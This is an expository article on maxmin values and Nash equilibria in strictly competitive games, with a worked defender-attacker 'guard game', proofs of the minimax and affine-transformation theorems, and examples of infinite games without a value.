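# Maxmin Value and Nash Equilibrium in Strictly Competitive Games as Robustness Targets

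## Maxmin value, Nash equilibrium and strict competition

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results also depend on what other people decide. A player's maxmin value (many sources write "maximin value" or "security level") is the highest expected payoff that the player can guarantee whatever the opponent does. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing strategy alone. In most games, preparing for the worst and playing an equilibrium strategy call for different choices. The two agree in strictly competitive games, in which the players rank outcomes in opposite orders. A Nash equilibrium of such a game gives each player exactly their maxmin value, and the strategies that guarantee this value are exactly the equilibrium strategies. The maxmin value is therefore a natural figure to consider when defending a border crossing, a public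 language model or anything else against an adversary.

### The guard game

A defender can guard one of two channels, A or B, and an attacker picks one to attack. Neither sees the other's choice before choosing. The defender loses nothing if the attacked channel is guarded, but otherwise loses 4 on channel A or 1 on channel B. The attacker gains whatever the defender loses. In the payoff matrix, each row is an action of the defender, each column is an action of the attacker, and each cell lists the defender's payoff first.

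| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| **Guard A** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Guard B** | −4, 4 | 0, 0 |

The two payoffs add up to zero in every cell, so this is a zero-sum game. Besides ranking the outcomes, the payoffs imply that the defender is indifferent between a certain hit on B and a one-in-four chance of a hit on A. Average payoffs are therefore a meaningful measure of what the defender wants.

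A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest payoff against a given strategy of the opponent. If the attacker attacks A, the defender's best response is to guard A. The attacker's best response is then to attack B, the defender's is to guard B, and the attacker's is to attack A again. This cycle never ends, so no pair of single actions is a Nash equilibrium.

### What the defender can guarantee

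The guarantee of a strategy is its lowest expected payoff across all strategies of the opponent. If the defender always guards A, the worst case is an attack on B, so the guarantee is −1. If the defender always guards B, the worst case is an attack on A, so the guarantee is −4. Using only these two strategies, the defender can guarantee at most −1.

A mixed strategy, which is a probability distribution over a player's available actions, does better. Let the defender guard A with probability *p* and B with probability 1 − *p*. An attack on A then succeeds with probability 1 − *p*, and an attack on B with probability *p*, so the defender's expected payoff is

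- −4(1 − *p*) against an attack on A,
- −*p* against an attack on B.

As *p* goes from 0 to 1, the first expression rises from −4 to 0 and the second falls from 0 to −1. The guarantee is whichever of the two is lower. An attacker who also randomises achieves only some average of the two, and an average cannot lie below the lower of them, so it is enough to check the two pure attacks. Below the crossing point the attack on A hurts more, above it the attack on B does, and the guarantee is therefore highest where they cross:

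4(1 − *p*) = *p*, which gives *p* = 0.8.

Guarding A with probability 0.8 yields −0.8 against either attack. This is the defender's maxmin value, and the mixture that secures it is the maxmin strategy. (The two 0.8s agree only because a hit on B happens to cost 1.)

In *An Introduction to Game Theory*, Osborne (2000) uses the same two crossing lines to find maxmin strategies. In his example, each of player 1's actions guarantees −1, and mixing them with probabilities 2/5 and 3/5 guarantees 1/5. The lecture notes *Two-person Zero-Sum Games* make the same calculation for matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Showing a fixed side guarantees −1, and tossing the coin guarantees 0.

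Mixing helps because the attacker cannot react to a draw that has not happened yet. John von Neumann reached the maxmin value by imagining an opponent who has found out the player's strategy, which the rules of the game do not allow. *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem* (Kjeldsen, 2001) reconstructs the argument. Against such an opponent, a player should choose the strategy with the best worst-case result, and that strategy guarantees at least the same result if the opponent knows less. In the guard game, the defender could publish the probability 0.8 without losing anything, as long as the outcome of each draw stays secret until the attacker has moved.

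If an unguarded hit causes a loss of *a* on channel A and *b* on channel B, the same steps give a probability of *a*/(*a* + *b*) for guarding A and a maxmin value of −*ab*/(*a* + *b*). With *b* = 1, raising *a* from 4 to 9 raises the probability from 0.8 to 0.9 and lowers the value only from −0.8 to −0.9. The value never drops below −1, however large *a* is, because the defender can always guard A and accept the loss on B.

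### Equilibrium and the value of the game

If the attacker attacks A with probability 0.2 and B with probability 0.8, the defender expects −0.8 whichever channel they guard. The attacker can therefore hold the defender to −0.8, which is also the most the defender can secure. Game theorists call this number the value of the game. Without mixing, the two figures differ. The defender can secure only −1, while an attacker confined to a single channel can hold the defender only to 0, since a defender who knows the channel will guard it.

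These two mixtures form a Nash equilibrium because neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. When the attacker picks A one time in five, every defender strategy yields the defender −0.8. When the defender guards A four times in five, both attacks yield the attacker 0.8. More generally, von Stengel proves in *Equilibrium Computation in Games* that a mixed strategy is a best response exactly when every action it uses with positive probability is itself a best response.

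Once the attacker plays the equilibrium mixture, the defender does equally well with any probability of guarding A, including never guarding it and always guarding B. The reason to guard A with probability 0.8 is that the attacker could change its strategy to exploit any other probability. The attacker mostly targets B, even though a hit there is worth less, because the defender usually guards A.

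Osborne distinguishes the maxmin mixture, which in a game like this one equalises the player's *own* payoff across the opponent's actions, from a mixture in Nash equilibrium, which equalises the *opponent's* payoff across the actions that the opponent uses. In the guard game one payoff is the negative of the other, so a single mixture does both. Outside zero-sum games, the two calculations need not give the same number.

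### Strict competition

Strict competition requires only that the players' preferences be opposed, and zero-sum payoffs are a convenient way to represent this. An attacker who collects 10 for every unit of damage plus a fixed fee of 3 makes the same choices as the attacker in the matrix, although the payoffs no longer sum to zero.

The definition of strict competition depends on whether the players may randomise. For single actions, Osborne calls a game strictly competitive if the two players rank its outcomes in opposite orders. When mixed strategies are allowed, he also requires the players to have opposite preferences between any two pairs of mixed strategies. From here on, "strictly competitive" means this stronger condition. When it holds, one can always rescale the players' payoffs so that they sum to zero.

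An attacker in the guard game who values a hit on A at 2, a hit on B at 1 and a blocked attack at 0 ranks the three outcomes in exactly the reverse of the defender's order. But both players prefer a certain hit on B to a one-in-three chance of a hit on A with the attack otherwise blocked. The defender gets −1 from the certain hit and an expected −4/3 from the gamble, while the attacker gets 1 and an expected 2/3. Because they share this preference, the game is not strictly competitive. In Osborne's example, which has the same structure, player 1 is indifferent between a certain payoff of 2 and a gamble that pays 5 with probability 2/5 and otherwise nothing, while player 2 receives 1 from the certain outcome and an expected 3 from the gamble.

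This condition is demanding in practice. An observer may be able to tell which outcomes an attacker prefers, but can seldom tell how the attacker would weigh a small, certain success against a larger, uncertain one.

### Where the ideas come from

Randomising for protection is older than game theory. Osborne traces it to a letter of November 1713 about the card game le Her, in which a correspondent named Waldegrave found mixtures that secured each player a fixed expected result whatever the other did. The French mathematician Émile Borel took up mixed strategies in a series of notes from 1921 onwards. Kjeldsen recounts that Borel found protective mixtures for symmetric games with three and with five strategies but long believed that larger games would have none. Von Neumann (1928), in *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele*, disproved this by showing that in every two-player zero-sum game with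 finitely many strategies, the most one player can secure with mixed strategies equals the least to which the other can limit that player. He later wrote that he had felt there was "nothing worth publishing" before he had this minimax theorem. In 1944 he and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, the first coherent book on game theory. It gave a much simpler, algebraic proof that drew heavily on one by Jean Ville, which Morgenstern had found by chance in a library. In 1950 John Nash dropped the zero-sum restriction, defined equilibrium for any number of players with any payoffs, and proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium in mixed strategies. Nakayama, in *The Dawn of Modern Theory of Games*, calls him the founder of noncooperative game theory, which studies players who each choose for themselves.

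### The maxmin value as a robustness target

A robustness target is a payoff that a defender aims to secure against every opponent in a stated class. If the defender in the guard game sets a target of −0.8 and guards A with probability 0.8, the expected loss is at most 0.8 however the attacker chooses between A and B.

Osborne concedes that in some games it is not sensible to assume that the other player wants to minimise one's payoff. He gives two reasons for planning for the worst, which are that the opponent's interests may be diametrically opposed to one's own, or that one may want the highest payoff one can be sure of. The second reason requires no assumption about the opponent. The −0.8 was calculated from the defender's payoffs and the list of possible attacks, without the attacker's payoffs. The guarantee therefore also covers the attacker who values A at 2, and attackers who are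 confused or have some other aim, though a defender may be able to do better against them.

The guarantee covers only expected payoff, and a single round can go much worse. If the attacker goes for A, the maxmin strategy loses 4 one time in five. A defender who cannot survive a loss of 4 should either always guard A, which never loses more than 1, or replace the 4 in the matrix with a larger loss. The guarantee also depends on the model's strategies and payoffs being right. It does not cover an attacker with a third channel, and if the loss from a hit on B is really 2, the same mixture guarantees only −1.6 instead of −0.8.

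Defenders will often play a strategy whose worst-case payoff is below the target, the maxmin value. Exploitability is the maxmin value minus that worst-case payoff.

| Probability of guarding A | Worst attack | Guarantee | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | −1 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | B | −0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.8 | either | −0.8 | 0 |
| 0.5 | A | −2 | 1.2 |
| 0 | A | −4 | 3.2 |

Each percentage point too little guarding on A adds 0.04 to exploitability, while each point too much adds 0.01. A defender who is unsure of the arithmetic should therefore err towards guarding A too much.

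A strategy can also be highly exploitable while its results look good. Suppose the defender guards each channel half the time and has so far met only attacks on B. The average loss is 0.5, clearly better than the target, but against an attacker who chooses A it would be 2. Past results show only how a strategy does against the opponents it has met. Establishing what it guarantees requires finding the opponent's best response, which is trivial with two channels but can be very hard when there are too many possible attacks to list.

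The maxmin strategy also has a drawback. Kjeldsen notes that critics have found von Neumann's solution "too defensive", and the guard game supports them. Against an attacker who always picks B, a defender who noticed the habit could guard B and lose nothing, while the maxmin strategy still loses 0.8 a round. It earns the same against every attacker in this game, but in other games a maxmin strategy can earn more when the opponent plays badly. In a penalty kick example from von Stengel's lectures, the striker shoots left or right, and the goalkeeper dives left, dives right or waits. Shooting left scores with probability 0.5 against a left dive, 1.0 against a right dive and 0.7 against a goalkeeper who waits. The probabilities for shooting right are 1.0, 0.4 and 0.6 respectively. The striker's maxmin strategy is to shoot right one time in three, which scores with probability 2/3 against a goalkeeper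 who dives left or waits. Against one who dives right it scores with probability 0.8, so the striker benefits from that mistake without having to predict it.

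## Proofs that maxmin and Nash coincide under strict competition

In the guard game, the defender's maxmin strategy is also an equilibrium strategy, and the maxmin value is also the equilibrium payoff. Both hold in every zero-sum game that has an equilibrium. The proof takes only a few lines and extends to strictly competitive games with almost no change. The claim that every strictly competitive game is a zero-sum game in different units is harder to prove, and textbooks asserted it for decades without proof.

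### The equivalence in zero-sum games

Let *u*(*x*, *y*) be player 1's expected payoff when player 1 plays the mixed strategy *x* and player 2 plays *y*. In a zero-sum game, player 2 receives −*u*(*x*, *y*). The guarantee of *x* is the lowest value of *u*(*x*, *y*) over all *y*, and player 1's maxmin value is the highest guarantee.

Let the ceiling of *y* be the most that player 1 can get against *y*, which is the highest value of *u*(*x*, *y*) over all *x*. Player 2's worst-case payoff from playing *y* is minus this ceiling, so player 2's maxmin strategies are the ones with the lowest ceiling.

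When player 1 plays *x* and player 2 plays *y*, the payoff *u*(*x*, *y*) is at least the guarantee of *x* and at most the ceiling of *y*, so no guarantee can exceed any ceiling. The maxmin value is therefore at most the lowest ceiling. If the two are equal, that number is the value of the game.

A pair (*s*, *t*) is a Nash equilibrium of a zero-sum game if and only if the game has a value and *s* and *t* are both maxmin strategies. Rubinstein (2005) proves this theorem in *Zero Sum Games* along the following lines. Suppose that (*s*, *t*) is a Nash equilibrium.

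1. Player 2 cannot gain by leaving *t*, so *u*(*s*, *y*) ≥ *u*(*s*, *t*) for every *y*. The guarantee of *s* is therefore *u*(*s*, *t*).
2. Player 1 cannot gain by leaving *s*, so *u*(*x*, *t*) ≤ *u*(*s*, *t*) for every *x*. The ceiling of *t* is therefore *u*(*s*, *t*) too.
3. No guarantee exceeds any ceiling, and here a guarantee equals a ceiling. So *s* has the highest possible guarantee, *t* has the lowest possible ceiling, and the game has the value *u*(*s*, *t*).

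For the converse, suppose that the game has the value *v* and that *s* and *t* are maxmin strategies.

1. The guarantee of *s* is *v*, so *u*(*s*, *y*) ≥ *v* for every *y*.
2. The ceiling of *t* is *v*, so *u*(*x*, *t*) ≤ *v* for every *x*.
3. Setting *y* = *t* in step 1 and *x* = *s* in step 2 gives *u*(*s*, *t*) = *v*.
4. Replacing *v* by *u*(*s*, *t*) in both steps shows that neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

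A pair of maxmin actions is not a Nash equilibrium if the game has no value. In matching pennies where players cannot randomize, player 1 can guarantee a payoff of only −1, and player 2 cannot guarantee keeping that payoff below 1. Every action is a maxmin action, but no pair of actions is an equilibrium.

### Equal payoffs and interchangeable strategies

All equilibria of a zero-sum game therefore give player 1 the same payoff, the value of the game. Equilibrium strategies are also interchangeable. If (*s*, *t*) and (*s*′, *t*′) are equilibria, all four strategies are maxmin strategies, so (*s*, *t*′) and (*s*′, *t*) are also equilibria.

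Most games lack this property. In the Battle of the Sexes, two people want to spend the evening together but prefer different events. Going to either event together is an equilibrium. If each picks a strategy from a different equilibrium, they spend the evening apart. The lecture chapter *Strictly Competitive Games* points out that a player in a zero-sum game has no such coordination problem and can choose any maxmin strategy without considering which one the opponent will choose. This matters for a defender because an attacker will not help to coordinate.

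Roughgarden (2017), in *Barbados Lectures on Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics*, adds that the equilibria form a convex set. A defender with two maxmin strategies can therefore mix them in any proportion and still guarantee the value.

Rubinstein gives two further consequences as exercises. Raising some of player 1's payoffs, and lowering player 2's to match, never leaves player 1 worse off in equilibrium, and forbidding player 1 an action never leaves player 1 better off. Both follow because player 1's equilibrium payoff equals the maxmin value, the highest payoff that player 1 can guarantee. Raising payoffs cannot lower what any strategy guarantees, and removing an action cannot add a better strategy. Both results can fail in games that are not strictly competitive. In chicken, for example, a driver who cannot swerve may do better because the other driver will then swerve.

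### The linear program and the minimax theorem

The theorem does not establish that a game has a value. For finite games with mixed strategies, von Neumann's minimax theorem does, and it also leads to a method of computing the value. The modern proof treats player 1's problem as a linear program, which means maximising a linear expression subject to linear constraints. Let *aᵢⱼ* be player 1's payoff when player 1 takes action *i* and player 2 takes action *j*. Player 1 chooses probabilities *xᵢ* and a number *v* to

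- maximise *v*
- subject to *v* ≤ Σᵢ *aᵢⱼxᵢ* for every action *j* of player 2, with all *xᵢ* ≥ 0 and Σᵢ *xᵢ* = 1.

As in the guard game, it is enough to check player 2's single actions. The largest feasible *v* is the maxmin value. Player 2's problem is to choose probabilities *yⱼ* and a number *w* to

- minimise *w*
- subject to *w* ≥ Σⱼ *aᵢⱼyⱼ* for every action *i* of player 1, with all *yⱼ* ≥ 0 and Σⱼ *yⱼ* = 1.

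The smallest feasible *w* is the minmax value. The two programs are duals, so by the strong duality theorem of linear programming their optimal values are equal, and the game therefore has a value.

In the guard game, let *p* be the probability of guarding A and *q* the probability of attacking A. The defender maximises *v* subject to *v* ≤ −4(1 − *p*) and *v* ≤ −*p*, which gives *p* = 0.8 and *v* = −0.8. The attacker minimises *w* subject to *w* ≥ −(1 − *q*), the defender's payoff from guarding A, and *w* ≥ −4*q*, the payoff from guarding B. The two bounds are equal when 1 − *q* = 4*q*, so *q* = 0.2 and *w* = −0.8.

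The attacker's solution also proves that the defender cannot do better. Multiplying the defender's first constraint by 0.2, the second by 0.8 and adding them gives

*v* ≤ 0.2 × (−4)(1 − *p*) + 0.8 × (−*p*) = −0.8.

The terms in *p* cancel, so −0.8 is an upper limit for every defender strategy. Similarly, weighting the attacker's constraints by the defender's probabilities, 0.8 and 0.2, gives *w* ≥ −0.8. Each player's solution proves that the other's is optimal. Each player has only one maxmin strategy here, so the equilibrium is unique.

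A geometric argument shows why a finite game always has such certificates. Take any number *t*. For each mixed strategy of player 2, list the expected payoff that each of player 1's actions would earn against it. Because player 2 can mix, these lists form a convex set, meaning that it contains every point on the line segment between any two of its members. If some list has no entry above *t*, player 2 can hold player 1 to *t*. Otherwise the convex set does not touch the region where every entry is at most *t*, and a plane (or its equivalent in more dimensions) separates the two. None of the plane's coefficients is negative, since the region extends downwards without limit and would otherwise cross the plane. Scaled to add up to 1, the coefficients form a mixed strategy that earns player 1 more than *t* against every strategy of player 2. So for every *t*, either player 2 can hold player 1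 to *t* or player 1 can guarantee more. If the maxmin value were below the lowest ceiling player 2 can impose, neither would be possible for a *t* between them.

Roughgarden recounts that when George Dantzig explained linear programming to von Neumann in October 1947, von Neumann conjectured in reply that it was equivalent to the theory of games. Dantzig and others later made the link precise. The link is useful in practice because a computer can solve a linear program in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the matrix, whereas there is evidence that no comparably fast method exists for finding equilibria of two-player games in general.

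The matrix may be enormous, however, and the theory assumes that players can carry out any strategy in it. In another of Rubinstein's exercises, player 1 states a 20-digit number, and player 2 wins by repeating it. In theory, player 2 has a strategy that always wins, but many people would rather be player 1.

### Extending the result to strict competition

The equivalence proof uses player 2's payoffs only to translate between "player 2 cannot gain" and "player 1 cannot lose". This translation is valid under strict competition because the players rank outcomes in opposite orders. Player 2's maxmin strategies still minimize player 1's maximum payoff, because for any strategy player 2 chooses, the worst outcome for player 2 is the best for player 1. The theorem, the equal payoffs across equilibria and the interchangeability of equilibrium strategies therefore hold under strict competition without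 rescaling payoffs.

The two players' values no longer need to sum to zero. The attacker who collects 10 per unit of damage plus a fee of 3 still attacks A with probability 0.2, and the defender still expects −0.8. The attacker's maxmin value and equilibrium payoff are both 10 × 0.8 + 3 = 11.

This attacker's payoff is a rescaled version of the defender's loss, and the same is true in every strictly competitive game, at least when the game is finite. Khan, Pedersen and Schrittesser (2024), in *Two-Person Adversarial Games are Zero-Sum*, trace the claim to Luce and Raiffa, who relied on it in 1957 to confine their treatment of strictly competitive games to zero-sum ones. Robert Aumann stated it explicitly in a 1987 survey, writing that a game is strictly competitive exactly when some "appropriate choice of utility functions" makes the payoffs sum to zero. Adler, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou,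 in *A Note on Strictly Competitive Games*, complained in 2009 that Aumann had neither defined "appropriate" nor given a proof, and that other authors treated strictly competitive games as a genuinely wider class. They gave two proofs.

An easier result had sometimes been used in place of the missing one. If two people have opposite preferences over *all* lotteries on a set of outcomes, their utilities are rescaled negatives of each other. But players who randomise independently cannot produce every lottery. In the guard game, no pair of mixed strategies yields "guard A, attack A" half the time and "guard B, attack B" the other half. The definition of strict competition covers only the lotteries that independent mixing can produce, so a proof cannot assume that the players' preferences over other lotteries are opposite.

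### The affine-transformation theorem

Let *A* be the matrix of player 1's payoffs and *B* the matrix of player 2's losses, meaning player 2's payoffs with the sign reversed. Strict competition then means that whenever the players move from one pair of mixed strategies to another, the expected values of *A* and *B* both rise, both fall or both stay the same. The theorem is that under this condition there are numbers *λ* > 0 and *μ* with

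*bᵢⱼ* = *λaᵢⱼ* + *μ* in every cell.

In other words, *B* is a positive affine transformation of *A*, like a change from Celsius to Fahrenheit. Every such transformation clearly produces a strictly competitive game. Adler and colleagues prove the converse combinatorially in three steps.

The highest entries of *A* and *B* occupy the same cells. If a cell held the highest entry of *A* but not of *B*, the players could move to a cell that holds the highest entry of *B*. This would raise *B* without raising *A*, which strict competition rules out. The lowest entries also occupy the same cells, by the same argument.

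If *A* is constant, so is *B*, and the theorem holds trivially. Otherwise, we rescale each matrix by subtracting its lowest entry and dividing by the difference between its highest and lowest entries. The entries of the new matrices *A*′ and *B*′ range from 0 to 1, and the two matrices have their zeros in the same cells and their ones in the same cells. The rescaled game is still strictly competitive.

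**No cell can differ.** Let *D* = *B*′ − *A*′, and suppose that *D* is not zero everywhere. Pick the cell where *D* is furthest from zero and call its entry *d*. Also pick a cell where both matrices hold 1 and a cell where both hold 0. Let each player choose the action belonging to the 1-cell with probability *p* and the action belonging to the 0-cell with probability 1 − *p*. (If the two cells share a row or a column, only one player needs to mix.)

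As *p* goes from 0 to 1, the expected value of *A*′ moves continuously from 0 to 1, so at some *p* strictly between 0 and 1 it equals the entry of *A*′ in the chosen cell. Player 1 is then indifferent between the mixture and that cell. By strict competition player 2 is indifferent too, so the expected value of *B*′ equals the cell's entry in *B*′. Subtracting the two expected values shows that *D* has expected value *d* under the mixture. But this is a weighted average of entries no further from zero than *d*, and the 1-cell has positive weight and a *D* entry of zero. The average must therefore be closer to zero than *d*, a contradiction. So *A*′ and *B*′ are identical, and undoing the rescaling gives *λ* and *μ*.

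The algebraic proof treats a difference in expected payoff as a polynomial in the players' probabilities and shows that two such polynomials must be multiples of each other if they always have the same sign.

*General Matching Games* (2025) uses the theorem to convert strictly competitive games into zero-sum ones, which requires only the highest and lowest entries of each matrix. The theorem also gives a simple test of whether a game is strictly competitive, which is to rescale both matrices to run from 0 to 1 and compare them cell by cell. The table applies this test to the guard game, once with the fee-collecting attacker and once with the attacker who gains 2 from a hit on A and 1 from a hit on B.

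| Cell | Defender's payoff | Defender, rescaled | Fee attacker's loss, rescaled | 2–1 attacker's loss, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard A, attack A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Guard A, attack B | −1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Guard B, attack A | −4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Guard B, attack B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The guard game is strictly competitive with the fee attacker but not with the 2–1 attacker. When a blocked attack is worth the same on either channel, the game is strictly competitive only if the attacker's gain over a blocked attack is exactly four times as large for a hit on A as for a hit on B.

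### Opposed rankings are not enough

The 2–1 attacker and the defender rank the outcomes in opposite orders but agree about some gambles, including some that independent mixing can produce. Suppose the defender guards B and the attacker attacks A with probability 0.3 and B otherwise. The defender's expected payoff is then −1.2 and the attacker's is 0.6, so both would prefer "guard A, attack B", which gives them −1 and 1 respectively. The same is true whenever the probability of attacking A is between 0.25 and 0.5.

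The agreement changes the equilibrium. To keep this attacker indifferent, the defender must guard A with a probability *p* for which 2(1 − *p*) = *p*, so *p* = 2/3. The attacker still attacks A with probability 0.2, because that depends only on the defender's payoffs. The defender still expects −0.8 in equilibrium, but now guarantees only −4/3, or about −1.33, because an attack on A succeeds one time in three. The exploitability of the equilibrium strategy is about 0.53. (Game theorists call a game unprofitable when, as here, equilibrium pays each player only the maxmin value although the maxmin strategies are not an equilibrium.)

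The equivalence proof infers that if the attacker cannot gain by switching channels, the defender cannot lose from the switch. This step no longer holds. When the defender guards A with probability 2/3, the attacker gets 2/3 from either channel and cannot gain by switching from B to A, but the switch would raise the defender's expected loss from 2/3 to 4/3.

A smaller departure from strict competition also makes the equilibrium strategy guarantee less than the maxmin strategy, though the gap is smaller. *Strictly Competitive Games* uses a definition that compares only pure strategies, and illustrates it with a game of two rows and three columns. The players' payoffs sum to 7 in five cells and to 6 in the other. The players rank all six outcomes in opposite orders, but the cell that sums to 6 keeps the game from being strictly competitive once mixed strategies are included. The row player's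 equilibrium strategy plays the top row with probability 5/6 and guarantees 3.5, while the maxmin strategy plays it with probability 0.8 and guarantees 3.6.

Suppose preferences are nearly opposed, so that after some rescaling the attacker's gain differs from the defender's loss by at most *δ* in every cell. Then the exploitability of the defender's equilibrium strategy is at most 2*δ*. In equilibrium the defender gets at least the maxmin value, because playing the maxmin strategy would have secured it. If the attacker then changes strategy, the attacker's gain cannot rise, so the defender's loss can rise by at most 2*δ*. For the 2–1 attacker, doubling all the gains and subtracting 0.5 brings them within 0.5 of the defender's losses in every cell, so exploitability is at most 1. Its actual value is 0.53.

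### Beyond finite games

Many conflicts involve choosing a time, place or amount from infinitely many options. In 2023, Roberto Raimondo extended the affine-transformation theorem to games in which each player picks a number between 0 and 1 and payoffs vary continuously with the choice. Khan and colleagues dropped both restrictions. They require only that any mixture of two available strategies is also available, and that its payoff is the weighted average of the two strategies' payoffs. Under these conditions, a game is strictly competitive if and only if one player's payoff function is a positive affine transformation of the negative of the other's.

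One of their two proofs reduces the problem to a finite game with three actions for each player. They plot every pair of strategies as a point whose coordinates are the two players' payoffs, and draw a line through two points that give player 1 different payoffs. They then add any third pair and let each player choose only among the strategies in these three pairs. The theorem of Adler and colleagues applies to this small game and implies that all its points lie on a single downward-sloping line, which must be the one already drawn. Since the third pair was arbitrary, every point lies on that line. The other proof adapts a uniqueness result for utility functions that Peter Fishburn and Fred Roberts published in 1978.

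A game can be zero-sum after rescaling but have no equilibrium. A finite game always has a value if the players can use mixed strategies. An infinite game needs further conditions to guarantee one. Irving Glicksberg's 1952 theorem, for example, requires continuous payoffs and compact strategy sets (for sets of numbers, closed and bounded).

Abraham Wald's 1945 example is a game whose strategy sets are not compact. Each player names a positive integer, and the higher number wins. For any mixed strategy a player chooses, the opponent can name a number so large that the strategy almost never exceeds it. With 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, neither player can guarantee more than −1. *The Minimax Property in Infinite Two-Person Win-Lose Games* (Holzman, 2025) studies infinite games that always end with one winner and one loser. According to *Finite Approximations of the Sion–Wolfe Game* (Aspect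 and Ewerhart, 2026), Holzman found that such a game and all its subgames have values exactly when no subgame is a disguised version of Wald's game.

A game can lack a value even on a closed and bounded set. Jean Ville published an example in 1938, and Maurice Sion and Philip Wolfe published another in 1957. In the Sion–Wolfe game, player 1 picks *x* and player 2 picks *y*, both between 0 and 1. Player 1 receives

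- 1 if *y* < *x* or *y* > *x* + ½,
- 0 if *y* = *x* or *y* = *x* + ½,
- −1 if *x* < *y* < *x* + ½.

Player 2 receives the opposite. Player 1 can guarantee 1/3 by choosing 0 with probability 1/3 and 1 with probability 2/3, and no strategy guarantees more. Player 2 can hold player 1 to 3/7 by choosing ¼, ½ and 1 with probabilities 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7, and no strategy holds player 1 to less. Neither player can close the gap between 1/3 and 3/7, because each wants to choose a number closer to ½ than the other's while staying below ½, and the payoffs jump at exactly the points that determine who succeeds.

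The game has no Nash equilibrium, nor even an approximate one in which neither player could gain more than a very small amount by changing strategy. Aspect and Ewerhart cite a general result that a zero-sum game has a value if and only if it has approximate equilibria of every degree of accuracy. Player 1 can still guarantee 1/3, because a maxmin target does not depend on an equilibrium. Without a value, however, the opponent may be unable to prevent the defender from getting more than that target.

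The game has no value when the number in its rules is exactly ½, but a slightly larger number gives it the value 1/3 and a slightly smaller one gives it the value 1/2. Another way to obtain a value is to let players use generalised probabilities that are finitely but not countably additive. These can put all their weight "just below ½" without putting any on a particular number. *All Games* argues that they are the better choice for games with infinitely many actions, but Aspect and Ewerhart note that if both players choose "just below ½", it is unclear who wins.

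Replacing the continuum with a fine grid, as one would on a computer, does not solve the problem either. Aspect and Ewerhart find that when the grid divides the interval into an even number of equal steps, at least four, the value is 2/5 however fine the grid is. With an odd number of steps, the value is 3/7 under the original payoffs, and 2/5, 1/3 or 1/2 under three slightly adjusted versions. The value of 1/2 is more than player 1 could get in the original game against a competent opponent.

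A strategy that is optimal on the grid can also do badly against opponents who leave it. On an even grid, player 1's optimal strategy chooses 0 with probability 1/5, the last grid point before ½ with probability 1/5, and 1 with probability 3/5. This guarantees 2/5 against opponents who keep to the grid. An opponent who picks a number between that last grid point and ½ reduces player 1's payoff to 1/5, when player 1 could have guaranteed 1/3 with a different strategy.

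## What theory says when the opponent has goals of its own

The 2–1 attacker departs only mildly from strict competition, because it still prefers the hit that harms the defender more. Other attackers have quite different goals. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) cites research on terrorism in which attackers also care about the cost of mounting an attack and the target's propaganda value, neither of which need matter much to the defender. Against such an opponent, the equilibrium strategy may guarantee far less than the maxmin strategy, and a defender who knows the attacker's aims may be able to do better than with either.

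### An attacker who prefers channel B

In this version of the guard game, the defender still loses 4 from a hit on channel A and 1 from a hit on channel B, but the attacker now gains 1 from a hit on A and 3 from a hit on B.

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| **Guard A** | 0, 0 | −1, 3 |
| **Guard B** | −4, 1 | 0, 0 |

If the defender guards A with probability *p*, this 1–3 attacker expects 1 − *p* from attacking A and 3*p* from attacking B. The two are equal at *p* = 0.25, so in equilibrium the defender guards A only a quarter of the time. As in the earlier versions of the game, the attacker attacks A one time in five and the defender expects −0.8. The attacker expects 0.75.

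The defender's equilibrium strategy now guarantees only −3, because an attack on A would succeed with probability 0.75 and the defender would lose 4 each time it did. The maxmin strategy still guards A with probability 0.8 and guarantees −0.8.

| Attacker's gains (A, B) | Equilibrium probability of guarding A | Equilibrium payoff | Guarantee | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 1 | 0.80 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 0 |
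| 2, 1 | 0.67 | −0.8 | −1.33 | 0.53 |
| 1, 1 | 0.50 | −0.8 | −2 | 1.2 |
| 1, 3 | 0.25 | −0.8 | −3 | 2.2 |

In equilibrium, the defender leaves the more damaging channel open most of the time, because its mixture must make the attacker indifferent between the channels and this attacker has more to gain from B. The defender's equilibrium payoff is the same in every row, so it does not show how much the guarantee has fallen.

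### What to play in an unprofitable game

The attacker's maxmin strategy is to attack A with probability 0.75, which yields an expected payoff of 0.75 whichever channel the defender guards. No other mixture guarantees as much. Both players therefore get exactly their maxmin values in equilibrium, which makes the game unprofitable. However, neither player's maxmin strategy is an equilibrium strategy.

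The defender can guarantee its equilibrium payoff *v* if both players use all their actions in equilibrium and the defender also has a mixture that yields the same payoff *c* against every attack. The attacker's equilibrium mixture gives the defender *v* whatever the defender does, so playing the equalising mixture against it yields both *c* and *v*, and the two must be equal. The defender cannot guarantee more than *v*, because the attacker can always hold it to *v* by playing that equilibrium mixture. An attacker who cared only about hurting the defender would choose the same mixture.

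In 1990, Manfred Holler characterised the unprofitable games in which each player has two actions. Pruzhansky (2011) studied larger games with completely mixed equilibria, in which the players use every action. *Maximin play in completely mixed strategic games* (Pruzhansky, 2013) restates the 2011 result that, under fairly general conditions, maxmin strategies in these games guarantee the same expected payoff as the equilibrium strategies.

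What to play in such games is an old dispute. The economist John Harsanyi discussed this one in 1964:

| | *x* | *y* |
|---|---|---|
| ***x*** | 3, 1 | 0, 2 |
| ***y*** | 1, 4 | 2, 0 |

In equilibrium, the row player chooses *x* with probability 4/5 and the column player chooses *x* and *y* with equal probability, for payoffs of 1.5 and 1.6 respectively. The players can guarantee the same payoffs with different strategies, in which the row player chooses *x* with probability 1/4 and the column player chooses *x* with probability 2/5. Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026) point out in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* that the row player's equilibrium strategy yields only 0.4 if the column player switches to *y*.

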